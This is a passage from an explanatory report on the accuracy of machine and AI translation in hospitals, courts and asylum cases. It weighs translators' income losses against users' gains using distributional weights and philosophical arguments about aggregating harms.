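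Visitors who knew Spanish well spotted the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy sentences but not wrong meanings, and those with none noticed neither. The last two groups chose the wrong picture more often when an error was misleading, but visitors were about as confident with faulty translations as with correct ones. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the researchers could have missed a small effect in that group.

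The visitors also learned after each choice whether they had been right, which most users never do. Even with this feedback, a clumsy but harmless sentence made them about as reluctant to use the tool again as a misleading one did.

Better software can therefore make fewer errors overall but more that go unnoticed. Suppose an old system gets 20 sentences in 100 wrong, and 12 of those read so oddly that the reader asks for help. A newer system gets 10 wrong, but only one of those reads oddly. The total number of errors has halved, but the number that go unnoticed has risen from eight to nine.

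Carol Bereuter, a medical translator quoted by Colliander, saw an AI text turn the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", which multiplies a dose by a thousand. She finds such errors much harder to spot now that the text flows naturally. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* evaluated 400 translations by GPT-4o and found potentially harmful errors despite generally good readability ratings.

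### Hospital instructions and consultations

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared software with professional translators on 34 sheets of advice that Seattle Children's Hospital had given families when a child went home. Professionals and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system, each translated all 148 sections of the sheets. Other translators scored the results without knowing which were which. An error counted as clinically significant if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

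| Language | Sections with such an error, software | Sections, professionals | Whole sheets with such an error, software | Whole sheets, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |

The gap in whole Spanish sheets (8 against 4) could be chance. The professionals were far from perfect, so only the software's extra errors count as harm from using it.

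The hospital had avoided language models for fear that they would invent text, but other studies suggest that the models translate well, at least in Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 instructions to be accurate.

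*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 public versions of Microsoft Copilot, Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Copilot and Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in Albanian and Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 made none, but it translated only 12 texts, four into each language. A system that makes such an error in one text in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of translating all 12 without one.

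Conversation is harder to translate because doctors hesitate and change direction mid-sentence. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues read 14 passages from recorded consultations into the app in early 2026 and gave the same passages to trained interpreters. Professional translators translated the results back into English, and a clinician judged the differences. Across six languages, the app's version was clinically wrong in 28 of 84 cases and the interpreters' in 4. In Spanish and Vietnamese combined, the app was wrong in 4 of 28 cases and the interpreters in 1. In Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, the app got 5 of 14 wrong and the interpreter none.

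One mistranslation turned "every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "if you don't have a headache every morning". Some errors may have come from translating the text back into English. Google has released two newer speech-translation models since the test.

### Courts and asylum claims

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, built a translation system on top of Microsoft's and trained it with court glossaries and forms. Certified linguists checked 113 sections of its output, all from educational material. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts*, 80 percent of the Spanish sections needed no changes, 17 percent needed minor corrections and 3 percent had major errors. For Vietnamese, the shares were 57, 39 and 4 percent.

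The court planned to try the system next on one kind of juvenile dependency report in a single courtroom. These reports help judges decide whether children can stay with their parents. Then interpreters ran short, and in August 2025 the court introduced it for all such reports in every dependency courtroom, according to Sanchez and Howard (2025), in *Court Application for Translation (CAT)*, a presentation by two of its managers. The reports run to 75 pages or more. If each page had a 3 percent chance of a major error, the share of 75-page reports with at least one would be

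1 − 0.97⁷⁵ ≈ 90 percent.

The true rate could be higher, because the reports are harder to translate than educational leaflets, or lower, because the court has kept improving the system. Interpreters used to read the reports aloud to parents, and nobody seems to have measured how many errors they made.

At least 32 California county courts used a voice-translation app at counters and self-help centres at various times between about 2020 and 2026. CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal-aid advocates, gives examples of mistranslations, such as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and DUI (drunk driving) turned into IUD (a contraceptive device). The letter gives no error rate. The advocates had to use public-records requests to get the court data behind it.

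Readers can tell that a nonsensical translation is wrong, but subtler errors are easier to miss. The Stanford Legal Design Lab reports examples found by Cristina Llop, such as "warrant" translated as "court order", which makes it sound less serious. Lawyers may miss these errors too. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a survey of Polish legal practitioners who had high trust in general-purpose machine translation and showed little awareness of its risks.

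There are reported examples of wrong translations harming asylum claims, but no measured error rate. In one case described by Respond Crisis Translation, a group that supplies human translators, a woman wrote that "mi jefe" had abused her. The phrase can mean "my father", but the software translated it as "my boss", and the authorities at first refused her asylum. The Lowy Institute reports that an Afghan woman lost her claim after software changed "I" to "we". Asylum officers look for inconsistencies, so a translation error can make an applicant look dishonest.

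Context reported that one translator with Respond estimated in 2023 that machine translation had caused problems in 40 percent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. His cases may have reached him because something had already gone wrong, so the figure can't be generalized to all asylum claims. The examples, by contrast, leave out errors that nobody found.

### Languages with little text online

Translation software learns a language less well when little digital text exists in it, and some such languages have tens of millions of speakers. In Seattle, 92 percent of the machine-translated Somali sections had a clinically significant error, compared with 13 percent of the professionally translated ones. In the consultation study, the app was clinically wrong in 19 of 42 Amharic, Burmese and Swahili passages, while the interpreters were wrong in three, all Amharic.

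Accuracy already differed between languages in 2021, when Taira and colleagues rated Google Translate's translations of emergency instructions 94 percent accurate in Spanish and 55 percent accurate in Armenian, according to Spulak's *Machine Translation* (2025), a guide for American courts.

Newer models may have closed much of the gap for some languages. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back into English. A program scored how much of the meaning survived, with 1 as a perfect match. Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Spanish 0.954 and Tagalog 0.950. But no speaker of these languages checked the translations, and a long document with one wrong dose could still score highly.

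Other tests still show large gaps between languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on widely used languages and 75.4 on a group of African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 on that group, so the choice of model matters far more to speakers of those languages.

Two studies that used people or human translations as the standard suggest smaller differences. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), raters scored the accuracy of medical texts in Tetun, spoken in Timor-Leste, at 4.53 for human translations and 4.18 for a language model's, apparently out of 5. *Towards English - Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026) tested 230 passages with legal terms in Mizo, a language of north-east India. The software wrongly kept English words such as "evidence" in 22 percent of them, an error a Mizo reader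 can at least see, and changed the meaning of a term in 2 percent.

Scores for small languages are also less reliable, because the human translations that researchers use as the standard can be wrong. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports that speakers who rechecked samples from one widely used test found 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, and 4 in Japanese. A system could lose points for a correct translation when the standard is wrong. Most languages have no score, since even Google Translate covers less than 4 percent of the world's estimated 7,000 languages, according to the University of Edinburgh.

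### Compared with a professional or with nothing

Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Professional translation often takes several days, and by then the patient has gone home. So a hospital that hands out machine translations is mostly replacing English instructions, not professional translations.

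Without the software, 8 out of 100 Vietnamese-speaking patients would have had a professional translation and 92 would have had only English. At the Seattle error rates, switching to software gives about 3.5 more of the 8 a sheet with a clinically significant error. Of the 92, about 16 get a sheet without such an error and 76 get a faulty one. Whether the switch does good overall depends mostly on whether those 76 are better off with a faulty translation than with English.

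Many patients are probably better off with a faulty translation than with a sheet in English, since most of the translation is usually right. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, cites evidence that any language assistance improves patients' understanding compared with improvised help. Moorkens and colleagues argue that machine translation can save lives in a crisis such as an earthquake or a pandemic. But a patient given the English sheet knows that she doesn't understand it, so she may ring the ward or ask a relative, while a fluent translation with the wrong dose gives her no reason to do either.

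In courts, providing no translation may itself be a failure of duty. The CRLA letter describes staff in Yuba County who gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence English forms and told her to use Google Translate. The software was probably better for her than English forms alone, but the advocates argue that the law entitled her to proper language help, and by that standard she lost out.

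### When errors cancel the saving

The median sheet in Seattle had 243 words. At $0.12 a word, a professional translation costs $29.16, and the software costs almost nothing. Suppose that 2 percent of faulty sheets lead to a serious mistake, such as a wrong dose that sends the child back to hospital, and that each mistake costs $2,000. Both figures are invented, because the Seattle researchers didn't follow the patients.

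In Vietnamese, software produced 44 more faulty sheets per 100 than professionals did. The expected cost of the extra errors is

0.441 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $17.65 a sheet,

so the software still saves $11.51. The saving disappears when a serious mistake costs

$29.16 ÷ (0.441 × 0.02) ≈ $3,300.

| Language | Extra faulty sheets per 100 | Expected error cost per sheet | Cost per serious mistake at which the saving disappears |
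|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | $4.71 | $12,400 |
| Chinese | 29 | $11.76 | $5,000 |
| Vietnamese | 44 | $17.65 | $3,300 |
| Somali | 65 | $25.88 | $2,250 |

Even the Somali translations save money if a serious mistake costs $2,000, although 97 percent of those sheets were faulty. That result assumes that 2 percent of faulty sheets lead to a serious mistake. If 10 percent did, the Somali saving would disappear at a cost of about $450 per serious mistake, and the Vietnamese saving at about $660.

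A third option is to have a qualified translator check the machine's draft, as American health rules require for critical texts. If checking costs half as much as translating and brings errors down to the professional level, it costs less overall than unchecked software for Vietnamese once a serious mistake costs more than about $1,650.

### Who pays for the mistakes

In the Vietnamese example, the hospital saves $29.16 a sheet, while families and whoever pays for their care bear the $17.65 cost. The hospital may therefore choose the software even when a serious mistake costs $10,000 and the total loss far exceeds the saving. Complaints are unlikely to correct this, since a mother who gives the wrong dose may blame herself or the illness.

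Spulak points out that someone given a mistranslated hearing date may miss the hearing, and then face arrest or lose the case by default. The court that saved money on interpreters would record only that she didn't appear. An asylum seeker can be deported to the place she fled because of a mistranslation. Johari (2026) notes that the European Union has postponed its binding rules for high-risk AI in asylum decisions from August 2026 to December 2027. Applicants have less protection in the meantime.

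Wrong translations also harm readers of small languages, though less visibly, because translated pages can make up much of what they find online. The Open Knowledge Association, which has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 of them. Colliander reports that its translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publication, and that 5 to 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning. A small-language Wikipedia has fewer volunteers to make such corrections. Developers also train new systems on web text, so an uncorrected error in a small language can end up in later translations. This is less likely in Spanish, which has far more good text to outweigh the error.

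## Adding the gains and losses together

In the Vietnamese example above, a hospital that hands out unchecked machine translations saves $29.16 a sheet, while families and whoever pays for their care lose $17.65 on average. The net gain is $11.51 a sheet, but only if a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it and it doesn't matter that the hospital pays the families nothing. Any total for machine translation as a whole depends on the same two assumptions. Economists have proposed several ways to justify or replace them.

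### Could the winners pay the losers?

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require the winners to actually pay. The hospital passes, because it could pay the families $17.65 and keep $11.51. So does the company in the earlier example, which gained $160,000 a year from cheaper translation while its suppliers lost at most $80,000. An analyst who adds up everyone's gains and losses in dollars and looks for a positive total is applying the Kaldor-Hicks test, implicitly or explicitly.

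Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. An economy with one translator, one reader and two products can illustrate this.

| | Translator has | Reader has |
|---|---|---|
| Before translation software | 2 meals, 2 novels | 2 meals |
| After translation software | 2 novels | 2 meals, 2 novels |

The translator values one novel as much as two meals, and the reader values one meal as much as two novels. With the software, the translator loses two meals and the reader gains two novels. He could fully compensate her by giving her one novel and would still have one more than before, so the software passes the compensation test.

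Now suppose someone proposes banning the software, which would return the economy to producing four meals and two novels. If the translator kept her two novels and the reader got all four meals, she would be as well off as she was with the software. He would lose two novels, which are worth one meal to him, and gain two meals, so the ban passes the test too. Scitovsky therefore proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. In this example, neither the software nor the ban qualifies.

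This kind of contradiction requires a change large enough to shift what the whole economy produces, so translation alone is unlikely to cause one. A more realistic problem is that a change and its reversal can both fail the test, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it.

For instance, users who don't yet have free translation might be willing to pay $2 billion a year for it, but want $8 billion to give it up once they were used to it. Translators might want $3 billion to accept the software, because they would lose income and work they enjoy, but they might be able to pay only $1 billion to get rid of it. Introducing the software then fails the test, because users would pay less than translators want. Withdrawing it later also fails, because translators can't pay what users want.

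The chatbot surveys measured willingness to accept, which suits the question of whether to take away tools that people already have. The benefit would probably be smaller if the question were whether introducing the tools was worth the harm to translators.

### Weights for rich and poor

The Kaldor-Hicks test treats $100 as equally important to a millionaire and a cleaner. A distributional weight is a multiplier that makes a dollar count for more or less according to who gains or loses it. The usual formula is

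weight = (average income ÷ own income)^ε.

The power ε (epsilon) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At ε = 0, every weight is 1, which gives the unweighted sum. At ε = 1, a dollar to someone on half the average income counts twice as much as a dollar to someone on the average income, and at ε = 2 it counts four times as much.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for ε. Evidence such as surveys of life satisfaction at different incomes can narrow the range, but the choice of ε is partly a value judgement about how much a government ought to care about the difference between rich and poor.

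HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on judging proposals, uses the formula with median incomes and a power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. Analysts must first adjust household incomes for the number of people living on them (equivalisation), and they must show the weighted result next to the unweighted one. The Treasury doesn't require weights for every proposal, because the effort should match the size of the effects on different groups.

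The power may soon change. The Treasury had been using 1.3 for the weights and 1.0 for a similar number that helps set its discount rate. Both numbers describe how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The weights compare people alive today, while the discount rate compares today's population with a richer future one. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 1.25 for both and considered anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible.

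The University of York (2026) announced in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had cut the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. For the 45-year-old translator in the earlier example who loses her clients, this cut raises the present value of her loss from about $205,000 to $212,000.

It is less clear whether the weights changed. HM Treasury's web page *The Green Book* (2013), which lists every revision since 2013, describes the latest, of 28 October 2026, as a change to discounting and doesn't mention weights. Departments are therefore probably still using a power of 1.3. A power of 1.25 would make little difference, lowering the weight for a group on half the median income from 2.46 to 2.38.

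### American guidance with and without weights

The United States had official weights only briefly. On 9 November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget issued a version of Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, that let them weight costs and benefits by income and suggested a power of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, this version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. In April 2025 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes with one from 1992.

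Under the 2003 version, agencies add up gains and losses in dollars without weighting them by income, and describe separately who gains and who loses. That version also advises them to discount at both 3 and 7 percent, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes. An American agency would therefore report the 45-year-old translator's loss as both $212,000 and $164,000, without adjusting either figure for her income.

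*Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies could use distributional weights and that these would correct a bias against people with low incomes. The bias arises because analysts usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, and poor people can't pay as much. The benefit to a migrant who would spend her last $5 to understand a landlord's letter counts for less than the benefit to a tourist who would casually spend $10 to understand a menu.

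Income weights can justify a lot of waste. At a power of 1.3, a dollar for someone on a fifth of the average income counts as $8.10. A policy that took $8 from a person on the average income, delivered $1 to the poorer person and wasted the other $7 would count as a net gain. The government could help the poorer person far more cheaply by sending her a cheque.

### Weights inferred from the tax system

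The economist Nathaniel Hendren based a method on this objection. He derives each weight from what it would cost the government to give a dollar to people at a particular income level by changing their taxes.

Giving someone a dollar through the tax system rarely costs the government exactly a dollar, because people respond to taxes. If the government gives low earners a dollar more, some people earning slightly above the limit may work less to qualify, and the lost tax might bring the cost to $1.10. If it cuts high earners' taxes by a dollar, they may earn more and pay back 35 cents in tax, so the cost is 65 cents. With these invented numbers, the weights are 1.10 for low earners and 0.65 for high earners.

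A project that gives low earners $1 and costs high earners $1.50 would then score

1.10 × $1 − 0.65 × $1.50 ≈ $0.13,

and pass. Taking $1.50 from high earners through the tax system would raise only about 98 cents, which would pay for 89 cents of help to low earners. The project delivers a full dollar, so it beats the tax system. A project that delivered only 80 cents for the same $1.50 would fail, even if the formula with ε = 1.3 approved it.

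Hendren estimated from American tax data that a dollar for the poor should count roughly one and a half to two times as much as a dollar for the rich. The usual formula produces a much larger gap between someone on $15,000 and someone on $500,000. Hendren's method doesn't require analysts to choose an ε, but it depends on estimates of how people respond to taxes, which economists disagree about.

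Some researchers instead treat the same numbers as evidence of what politicians value. If politicians have deliberately chosen a tax system in which helping the poor costs extra, they presumably think a poor person's dollar is worth more. But tax laws also reflect lobbying and accidents of history, so this interpretation is less convincing than Hendren's.

For translation, the inferred weights would make little difference. American translators earn a bit more than the median worker, and chatbot users have a wide range of incomes, so the two groups' average weights should be close. The tax system also can't single out translators. A tax cut for people earning $42,000 gives the same amount to a translator whose income fell to that level from $60,000 as to a colleague who always earned that much.

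### A rough American ledger

Nobody has measured what machine translation is worth to Americans, but we can calculate what share of chatbots' value would have to come from translation to cover translators' losses. HM Treasury recommends a similar calculation for uncertain assumptions, and calls the point at which a proposal stops being good value a switching value.

If all 73,900 translators and interpreters in the United States lost 30 percent of the median salary, the loss would be

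73,900 × 0.30 × $60,170 ≈ $1.33 billion a year.

The 28,000 jobs that, by Frey's estimate, machine translation kept from being created would add at most

28,000 × $60,170 ≈ $1.68 billion,

for a total of $3.02 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the value of chatbots to American users at $172 billion a year. Translation would need to account for 0.8 percent of that to balance the smaller loss, and 1.8 percent to balance the larger one. If the total comes from the median user's valuation instead of the mean, it drops to about $16 billion, and the shares rise to 8 and 19 percent.

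About 4.5 percent of ChatGPT messages were requests for translation. If translation accounts for a similar share of chatbots' value to users, the gains easily cover the losses at the mean valuation but fall well short at the median. The result therefore depends heavily on the 12 percent of surveyed users who refused $500 to give up chatbots for a month, and who may not have used them for translation.

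The table tests other assumptions about the losses.

| Who loses what | Loss per year | Share of $172 billion needed | Share of $16 billion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 30% | $1.33 billion | 0.8% | 8% |
| Everyone loses 30%, plus the missing jobs at full pay | $3.02 billion | 1.8% | 19% |
| Everyone loses 30%, plus the missing jobs at the pay gap of $9,190 | $1.59 billion | 0.9% | 10% |
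| Only the self-employed lose, 30% each | $0.37 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| Only the self-employed lose, 70% each | $0.87 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| Every job disappears, plus the missing jobs at full pay | $6.13 billion | 3.6% | 39% |

Translation's 4.5 percent share of messages is larger than every figure in the third column, including the one for a world with no paid translators or interpreters. The whole occupation earns about $4.4 billion a year by this measure, which is small compared with almost any estimate based on more than 100 million users.

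### The weak points on the loss side

The 30 percent is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from Qiao and colleagues' estimate of 29.7 percent for freelancers on one platform in 2023, which covers only their translation income. Employees hold 72 percent of the jobs in the official count. Between 2023 and 2025 their number barely changed, and their median pay fell by only 0.3 percent after inflation. A 0.3 percent loss for all 53,200 employees would total about $9 million a year. Applying the 30 percent to them instead adds nearly $1 billion of losses for which there is no evidence.

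A 30 percent loss may be too high an estimate even for freelancers, because of how the study treated months without earnings. A loss of 14 to 25 percent of average earnings is more likely for that platform and period. But the data end in October 2023, and the number of translation projects on online marketplaces kept falling after that. The row in which the self-employed lose 70 percent allows for a much worse market today.

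The salary figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics is also a problem because it excludes the self-employed and assumes full-time work, although part-time work is common among translators and interpreters. For a freelancer who earned $20,000 a year from translation, a 30 percent loss would be $6,000, not $18,000. Using the median salary causes a smaller error in the opposite direction, because a total requires the mean, which is about 8 percent higher.

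The occupation also includes interpreters, among them sign language interpreters, whose work software has hardly touched.

Counting the missing jobs at full pay assumes the people who would have held them earn nothing, so the row with the $9,190 pay gap is more realistic. The losses and gains also come from different periods. The missing jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT, so the main cause was Google Translate and similar tools. The $172 billion probably includes little of the older software's value, so adding the older losses to the newer ones makes the gains look too small.

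The calculation leaves out people who lost their work between 2023 and 2025, when the official count fell by 4,400 jobs. They are in neither the 73,900 nor the 28,000, and counting the full pay for those jobs as lost would add about $265 million. The calculation also leaves out agencies' lost profits and the falling value of language skills in other jobs. According to wellbeing research summarised by HM Treasury, unemployment makes people unhappier than the drop in income alone would explain, so income is an incomplete measure of the harm even for translators whose pay is known exactly.

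### The weak points on the benefit side

The largest omission is probably the savings of paying clients. When a business stops paying a translator $100, it gains $100 minus whatever it loses from a worse translation. If it switched by choice, it presumably expected to gain something, so its gain should lie between zero and $100. The $172 billion covers individual users, so it leaves out most of these savings. If businesses' real gain were half of translators' lost income, every share in the first row of the table would halve.

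Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study is not a full account of welfare, because it omits producers' profits and side effects such as loss of expertise. The profits may not matter much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the total returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. The loss of expertise could matter more if hospitals and courts eventually run short of qualified translators. Translation errors that users don't notice also reduce the benefit, but survey answers don't reflect them.

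The result also changes with the year. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median user needed only $0.52 to give up chatbots for a month. With about 95 million users, that comes to

$0.52 × 95 million × 12 ≈ $0.6 billion a year

for everything people did with chatbots, less than half the $1.33 billion in the first row. By March 2026 the median had risen to $11.48. The same loss of income might therefore have exceeded the gains in one year and fallen well below them two years later. By the mean, the gains would have been larger in both years.

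### When weights make a difference

Weights matter most when the losers are much poorer than the winners, but American translators aren't poor on average. As a rough example, a translator might earn $60,000, while chatbot users each earn $50,000 and gain $10.

With ε = 1, economists measure a person's welfare by the logarithm of her income, so a given percentage change matters equally to everyone. If the translator loses 30 percent of her income, or $18,000, her welfare falls by

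ln(60,000 ÷ 42,000) ≈ 0.357.

Each user's welfare rises by about 10 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0002, so it takes about 1,780 users, who together gain about $17,800, to balance the translator's loss. This total differs from the unweighted one by only $200. The translator's income starts above the users' and ends below it, so the first dollars she loses count for less than theirs and the last ones count for more. These two effects nearly cancel out.

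For larger losses they no longer cancel out. The table gives the total in $10 gains that it takes to balance each loss.

| Translator's loss | Unweighted | ε = 1 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% ($18,000) | $18,000 | $17,800 | $17,800 | $17,900 |
| 70% ($42,000) | $42,000 | $60,200 | $68,700 | $97,200 |
| 90% ($54,000) | $54,000 | $115,100 | $157,100 | $375,000 |

The size of each person's loss therefore matters more than the average. If seven translators each lose 30 percent, their total loss is $126,000. If three of them lose 70 percent and the other four lose nothing, the total and average losses are the same. With ε = 1, it takes about $125,000 of small gains to balance the first case and $181,000 to balance the second. With ε = 2, the second case needs about $292,000.

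If the $1.33 billion in the first row of the ledger fell on three in seven translators in this way, it would count as about $1.9 billion with ε = 1 and $3.1 billion with ε = 2. To offset that loss, translation would have to provide 1.1 to 1.8 percent of the $172 billion based on the mean user's valuation, or 12 to 19 percent of the $16 billion based on the median's. Concentrating the losses can more than double the required share, while using the median instead of the mean multiplies it by almost eleven.

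Using a single weight for the whole loss would understate it. The Green Book formula gives the translator a weight of (50,000 ÷ 60,000)^1.3 ≈ 0.79, based on her income before the loss. With that weight, a 70 percent loss would count as about $33,000, less than half of the $68,700 in the table. The formula works well for small changes, but for a large loss the weight has to rise as her income falls.

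The calculation can also exaggerate the harm from a loss, because people rarely live on their own earnings alone. If the translator shares everything equally with a partner who also earns $60,000, her $42,000 loss takes each of them from $60,000 to $39,000. With ε = 1, it takes about $43,100 of small gains to balance that loss, compared with $60,200 if she lives alone. If a single person with no savings or benefits lost all her earnings, her income would be zero and the formula would give her loss infinite weight. Analysts avoid this by using what a household has to live on, which is one reason the Treasury's formula starts from household income.

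Analysts have to weight the gains too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people with higher incomes valued chatbots only slightly more, so the gains probably reach poorer users as well. Suppose three users earn $25,000, $50,000 and $100,000, and each gains $10. With ε = 1 and weights relative to $50,000, their gains count as $20, $10 and $5, for a total of $35 instead of $30. With ε = 2 the total is $52.50. Weighting the gains would therefore offset part of the extra weight on translators' large losses.

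Weighting American losses properly would require translators' household incomes before and after their clients switched to software, but no public source seems to have them.

Weights would change the result much more for freelancers in poorer countries, who do most of the work on some of the platforms that American clients use. With ε = 1, a dollar counts 7.5 times as much for a freelancer living on $6,800 a year, about the average income per person in developing economies, as for an American on the median salary of $50,980. With ε = 1.3, it counts nearly 14 times as much. Adjusting for lower prices in the freelancer's country would reduce those figures, but probably not to anywhere near 1. The American ledger counts only jobs in the United States, so it leaves this freelancer out. British guidance would also exclude her if her clients were in London, because HM Treasury defines social value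 as the value a proposal brings to UK residents.

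## Whether small gains to many can outweigh large losses to a few

In the weighted sums above, enough $10 gains could always balance a translator's loss, as long as she had some income left. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and they mostly argue about it using examples of headaches, broken bones and deaths.

### The case for adding up

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses a chain of comparisons to defend adding up small harms across people. Most people agree that it is worse for a great many people to have a mild headache than for one to sprain an ankle, and worse for a great many to sprain an ankle than for one to break one. Norcross argues that similar steps lead all the way up to death, so that enough mild headaches would be worse than one death.

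The same chain works for income. Ten translators losing half their income for good is arguably worse than one losing her whole career. Worse still is 1,000 workers losing a month's pay every year, or a million people losing $100 a year. If a billion people losing a dollar's worth of convenience a year is worse again, then it is also worse than one translator losing her whole career.

To avoid this conclusion, someone has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Norcross illustrates the problem with the second option using a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. Then whatever the driver picks, another option would have been better.

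Norcross also points out that societies already accept some deaths for the convenience of many. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would save many lives and only make travel less convenient, yet few people think the government must impose one. *Headaches* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point about coal miners who risk their lives to keep other people's lights on. Miners and drivers choose the risk to some extent, but Norcross replies that children, pedestrians and people who breathe exhaust fumes don't.

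*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998), a later paper, argues from tiny risks that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Most people would run a one-in-a-million risk of dying to avoid a day of headache. If five million people each ran that risk, about five would die, which is worse than one certain death. The appeal to what people would risk is persuasive because the person who runs the risk also gets the relief. A translator who loses her career for other people's convenience gets only her own small share of that convenience.

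Arnold Harberger proposed in 1971 that economists should normally add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. One common practical defence of this rule, which Hicks put forward in 1941, is that gains and losses even out over many changes. A translator who loses work to software, for example, benefits from online maps and cheap flights, which put other people out of work.

Whether other changes make up for the loss of the 45-year-old translator in the earlier example depends on how much she values them. In one survey, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, which is more than the $12,000 a year she lost by changing jobs. By that measure, a single free service makes up for her loss, although it gives her no money for rent. The high estimate of chatbot translation's value is $5.60 a month, or about $1,550 over 40 years at a 3 percent discount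 rate. She would need about 137 innovations worth that much to make up for her $212,000 loss.

Losses also even out only if they fall on different people each time. In the Swedish study of declining occupations, the lowest-paid workers lost the largest share of their earnings, so some people may lose repeatedly.

### A crushed hand and a football match

The best-known objection to adding up gains and losses across people comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury will get no worse if they wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon concludes that they should free him at once, however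 many people are watching.

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains why. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and that people can object only on the basis of what happens to them. Jones can object to an hour of agony, but each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. Nobody experiences the combined disappointment of a million viewers. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted, perhaps half in jest, that most people would switch off the match.

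If no claims ever add up, however, a lifeguard who can reach either one drowning swimmer or five has no obvious reason to save the five. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes Scanlon's 2002 admission that this part of the book had seemed the least satisfactory.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls the ban on adding up different people's reasons a mistake. Someone who objects to a principle has to consider everyone who would be burdened if it were rejected, and those people's reasons can add up if they are relevant to the decision. Relevance depends on how people are related as well as on how much is at stake. The station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, so it should do routine maintenance when few people are watching. But Jones's agony is reason enough to break that assurance, so the station then has no obligations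 to viewers that could be added up.

On this view, a government choosing between two equally good ways of helping translators should pick the one that inconveniences fewer users. The number of users could matter in that choice even if no amount of inconvenience justified giving translators no help. The government would still have to decide which translators suffer losses comparable to Jones's. Workers in Sweden's declining occupations lost 2 to 5 percent of their career earnings on average, which is much less severe than Jones's agony.

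### Which small claims count

Many philosophers want to save five swimmers rather than one and also to free Jones. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities allows this by leaving out gains and losses too small to matter when somebody else has much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, turns the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the largest total of claims that count, weighted by their strength.

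Voorhoeve decides whether a person's claim counts by asking whether she could permissibly put herself first if the choice were only between her and the person with the strongest claim. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend her money on her own cure even if the money could save a stranger's life instead, but someone with a headache may not. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, while no number of headaches can.

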